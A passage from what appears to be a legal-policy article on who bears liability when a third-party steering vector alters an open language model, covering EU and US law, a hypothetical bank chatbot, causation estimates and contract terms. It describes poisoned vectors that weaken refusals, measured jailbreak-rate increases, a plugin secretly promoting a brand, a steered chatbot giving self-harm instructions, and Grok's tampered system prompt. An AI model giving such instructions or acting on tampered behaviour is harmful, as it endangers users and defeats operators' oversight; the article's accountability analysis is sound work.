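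Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can breach the ban unintentionally if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers named refusal training as one possible safeguard. A company whose image generator depends on refusals would therefore take a legal risk by installing a steering layer that weakens them, however little compute the layer used.

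### Vulnerability reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU, including components sold separately. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

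A commercial steering plugin falls under these rules. If criminals took over its release process and published malware, as happened to LiteLLM, the vendor would have to report it. A hosted service is often outside the Act unless it forms part of a product that the customer installs. Developers who publish open-source code without commercial activity do not have to report such incidents.

The rules fit vectors less well. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a vector that an attacker has poisoned to weaken refusals arguably creates one. It is much less clear that an honest vendor must report a vector that accidentally makes jailbreaks somewhat more effective. A dishonest vendor would have to report its own attack and is unlikely to do so.

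### The new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives victims a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. EU consumers have been able to claim for defective products since 1985, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page explains, and the new directive clearly extends that right to software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that anyone was careless.

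Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and at least Austria will miss it. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until Austria passes a law, its courts will generally have to apply existing law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

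Under the directive, a component can be intangible, and the manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. The directive does not treat information as a product, but a vendor seems to have a weak case for excluding its vector on that ground. Like the vector, a model's weights are just numbers, yet the directive plainly covers AI systems.

Liability also depends on who controls later changes. A manufacturer remains responsible for updates it supplies or approves, and for failing to supply necessary safety updates while it controls the software. A vendor that can replace its customers' vectors remotely would therefore remain responsible for the replacements. An operator that substantially modifies a chatbot without the manufacturer's consent becomes liable as a manufacturer, but it can avoid liability for defects in parts the modification did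 not affect.

The outcome of a case could depend on records. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the link is likely. An operator that never recorded which vector was active would have little evidence to rebut such a presumption.

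The directive has a large gap for chatbots that give financial advice. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money they lose. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Free open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the result.

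The Commission planned a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims bring fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over reviving such rules. For now, claims for lost money depend mostly on national contract and negligence law.

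### The United States

US law applies to steering vendors mainly through statutes written for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. An obvious target would be a vendor whose plugin, like the one Yan and colleagues built, was advertised as strengthening refusals but secretly promoted a brand.

The FTC has a weaker case against a vendor whose customers misuse a legitimate tool. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025.

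The Consumer Financial Protection Act bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by firms that offer financial products to consumers. It also covers companies that provide those firms with a material service, which might include steering vendors. In June 2023, the federal banking regulators issued guidance telling banks that using a third party does not reduce their own responsibility.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. This would cover malware hidden in a plugin. A poisoned vector could count as "information" that impairs a system, but no court appears to have considered one. The vendor would also argue that the operator authorised the installation.

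Two California laws are relevant, both in force since January 2026. SB 53 imposes transparency and reporting duties on developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that a company that only steers models would not meet. Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The word "modified" seems broad enough to include steering, but the law creates no new liability, and a vendor could still argue that something else caused the harm.

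Where these statutes don't apply, victims have to rely on state tort law. A component supplier is generally liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially helped integrate it into a product and that integration made the product defective. A vendor that chose the layer and steering strength for a particular customer would be more exposed to liability than one that published a vector for anyone to download.

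Courts have only begun to apply product liability law to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims over a chatbot could proceed, including one against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the underlying model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on component suppliers.

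Tort law often excludes purely financial losses, which leaves claims for breach of contract, breach of warranty or misleading statements. But open-source licences typically disclaim all warranties, and commercial software contracts often cap the vendor's liability.

### A bank's chatbot gives harmful advice

Suppose a developer releases an open model with 8 billion parameters. A vendor sells a vector that makes the model warmer and less hesitant, and recommends which layer to apply it to and at what strength. A bank in the EU buys the vector and asks its cloud host, which runs the model, to install it. The bank tests the chatbot with 100 ordinary questions and no harmful ones, then launches it under its own name in January 2027.

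The chatbot harms two customers. It advises one to move her savings into a single risky fund, and she loses €30,000. The other, in despair over his debts, asks about ways to hurt himself. The original model would probably have refused, but the steered one gives him instructions, and he is injured.

The bank and the host share the operator's role here, since the bank decides what to install and the host runs it.

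| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out | What it promised | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights and their documentation | How often the original model refuses, but nothing about this vector | Little, under an open licence that disclaims warranties | Its own safety tests |
| Vendor | The example texts, the vector and the recommended settings | Any side effects it measured, and published evidence that such vectors can weaken refusals | A warmer model, and perhaps a safe one | How it made and tested the vector, if it kept records |
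| Cloud host | The machines, the engine and the logs | Which vector was running, but not necessarily what it did | A secure service that ran the bank's chosen settings | The settings behind each answer, if it logged them |
| Bank | The chatbot's purpose, the choice of vector, the tests and the filters | The risks its customers face, and the gaps in its own tests | Competent service to its customers | What it approved and what the chatbot wrote |

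The injured customer has the better claim. If the country has adopted the new directive, he can claim against the bank as manufacturer of the chatbot and against the vendor as manufacturer of a defective component. Either may have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the other. The bank could not avoid liability with a disclaimer in its terms of use.

The customer who lost money can't use the directive. She would have to sue the bank under national law, for instance for breaking its duties as an adviser. If the chatbot recommended the fund to her personally, EU rules on investment advice probably apply, and they require the bank to check that an investment suits the customer. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority warned that management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The customer has no contract with the vendor, so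 suing it directly would be difficult.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also makes banks fully responsible for meeting their obligations when they use outside technology services. It requires written contracts with those suppliers. The company hosting the model is clearly one of them. A vendor that hosts or maintains its steering product probably is too, but one that sold a single file and provides no ongoing service may not be.

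The AI Act adds little in this example. The chatbot has to identify itself as AI, but even after December 2027 the high-risk rules will cover it only if it also does something like assess creditworthiness. In that case, the bank would need a written agreement with the vendor.

### Did the vector cause the harmful answer?

The vendor's best defence may be that the model could have given the same answer without the vector. Investigators can replay the customer's prompt many times with and without it. If the harmful answer appears with probability p₁ with the vector and p₀ without it, and the vector never prevents a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have given, the chance that the vector was responsible for a particular harmful answer is

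1 − p₀ / p₁

Published averages give a rough range for the chance that a steering vector caused a given harmful response. The compliance vector that Xiong and colleagues tested raised the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B on plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%, so the chance is about 95%. The difference-in-means vector that Goyal and Daumé tested raised the rate of unsafe responses from Llama-3.1-8B under jailbreaks from 45% to 73%, so the chance is about 38%.

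Many courts ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. Under that test, a vendor could lose the first case and win the second, even though the second vector produced 28 extra unsafe responses per hundred attempts. A vendor can escape liability more easily when the original model was less safe. A court might avoid this result by asking whether the vector contributed materially to the harm, or by dividing damages proportionally, but legal systems differ on both.

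The host followed the bank's instructions, so it would bear little of the blame unless it loaded the wrong file, ignored a warning or lost the logs. Its main role would be to provide evidence of what happened. If it had offered the vector as a feature of its own service, its responsibility would be much like the vendor's.

The developer has an even stronger position, because it neither chose nor saw the vector. If it supplies the model commercially, the open-source exemption from product liability might not apply, but it could argue that someone else's modification caused the defect.

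If the vendor had poisoned the vector deliberately, the bank could add a claim for fraud. The injured customer could still claim against the bank, since product liability doesn't depend on whether the bank knew about the poisoning.

### Who should carry the main duty?

The argument for holding the operator responsible is that only the operator can test the vector together with the system prompt and any other edits, which the vendor may not know about. The operator also chooses which users are exposed and can switch the vector off. Customers know the operator but may never have heard of the vendor. A British Columbia tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), holding the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

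One argument for holding the vendor responsible is that it knows more about the layer and can run some tests once for all its customers. The vendor has seen the original texts and knows what it was trying to achieve, while an operator can fail to find a hidden trigger even after a thorough search. If a standard safety test costs €5,000 and 500 customers each run it, they spend €2.5 million on results the vendor could have published for €5,000. But a small vendor may be unable to pay for serious harm, and an anonymous person who uploads a vector may be impossible to find.

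One reason to place the main duty on developers is that they are often large, identifiable and knowledgeable about their models. They could also try to train refusals that survive steering, which would benefit every later user. But no current method appears to do this reliably for open models, and developers can't inspect every vector that strangers will make. If developers had to pay for all the harm that others' edits cause, many would probably stop releasing weights.

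On balance, the operator should answer to the public for the whole service and be able to recover losses from the vendor when they result from effects that the vendor hid or should have found in standard tests. The developer should disclose how its model behaves and any known weaknesses. When a bank and a host share the operator's role, the bank should bear most of the duty because it approved the combination. EU product liability and banking rules already come close to this division of responsibility. The AI Act does so only for high-risk uses, and the US has no equivalent rule specific to AI components.

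### What to put in the contract

An operator can create by contract most of the duties that the law leaves out. For a steering layer, the most useful terms are:

- The vendor identifies the exact file, model, layer and strength that its promises cover.
- The vendor states that it knows of no undisclosed effects, and supplies the results of named safety tests with and without the vector.
- The vendor keeps the example texts for an agreed period and shows them to an independent auditor in a dispute.
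- The vendor changes nothing without notice and reports a suspected compromise within 24 hours.
- The operator may test the layer, publish safety problems and switch the layer off at any time.
- The vendor pays for harm from hidden functions without a cap, and carries insurance for other claims.

The file and settings need to be exact because the parties could otherwise dispute which version a promise that "the product is safe" covers. The 24-hour limit would help an operator meet any reporting deadlines of its own. Insurance matters because an indemnity from a start-up with no money is worth little.

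A vendor will want terms too, and some are reasonable, such as refusing responsibility if the operator doubles the steering strength or uses the vector on another model. The Product Liability Directive also lets a small software company have a business customer waive its right to recover compensation from the company. A bank that signs such a waiver bears the full loss of any compensation it pays, although the injured person can still sue the vendor directly.

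Companies may also try to pass losses on to their customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. Such a term can't remove the directive's protection for injured people, and EU consumer law can make unfair terms in consumer contracts unenforceable. Business clients have fewer protections.

### Telling the public: the Grok precedent

When a company discovers that someone has tampered with its model's behaviour, it also has to decide what to tell people. xAI faced this decision in May 2025, when its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed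 the review process for prompts.

This was an internal change to a prompt and involved no steering vector or outside vendor. It is still a useful precedent because xAI disclosed when the change occurred, which component it affected and which control had failed. xAI also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. The statement did not name the person responsible or give the number of affected answers.

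Grok's published prompts did not show the rest of its software. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying model. A steering layer is also separate from the model and would not appear in published prompts.

An operator that followed xAI's example after discovering a bad vector would need to disclose more than xAI did, because people can understand a published prompt but can't interpret a list of 4,096 numbers. The operator could publish the vector's hash, when and at what settings it was used, the number of answers it affected, and examples of the same questions answered with and without it. It should also contact customers who received dangerous advice. Grok's answers were so strange that users noticed the change within hours, but a bank customer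 who receives bad advice that sounds plausible has no reason to suspect it.
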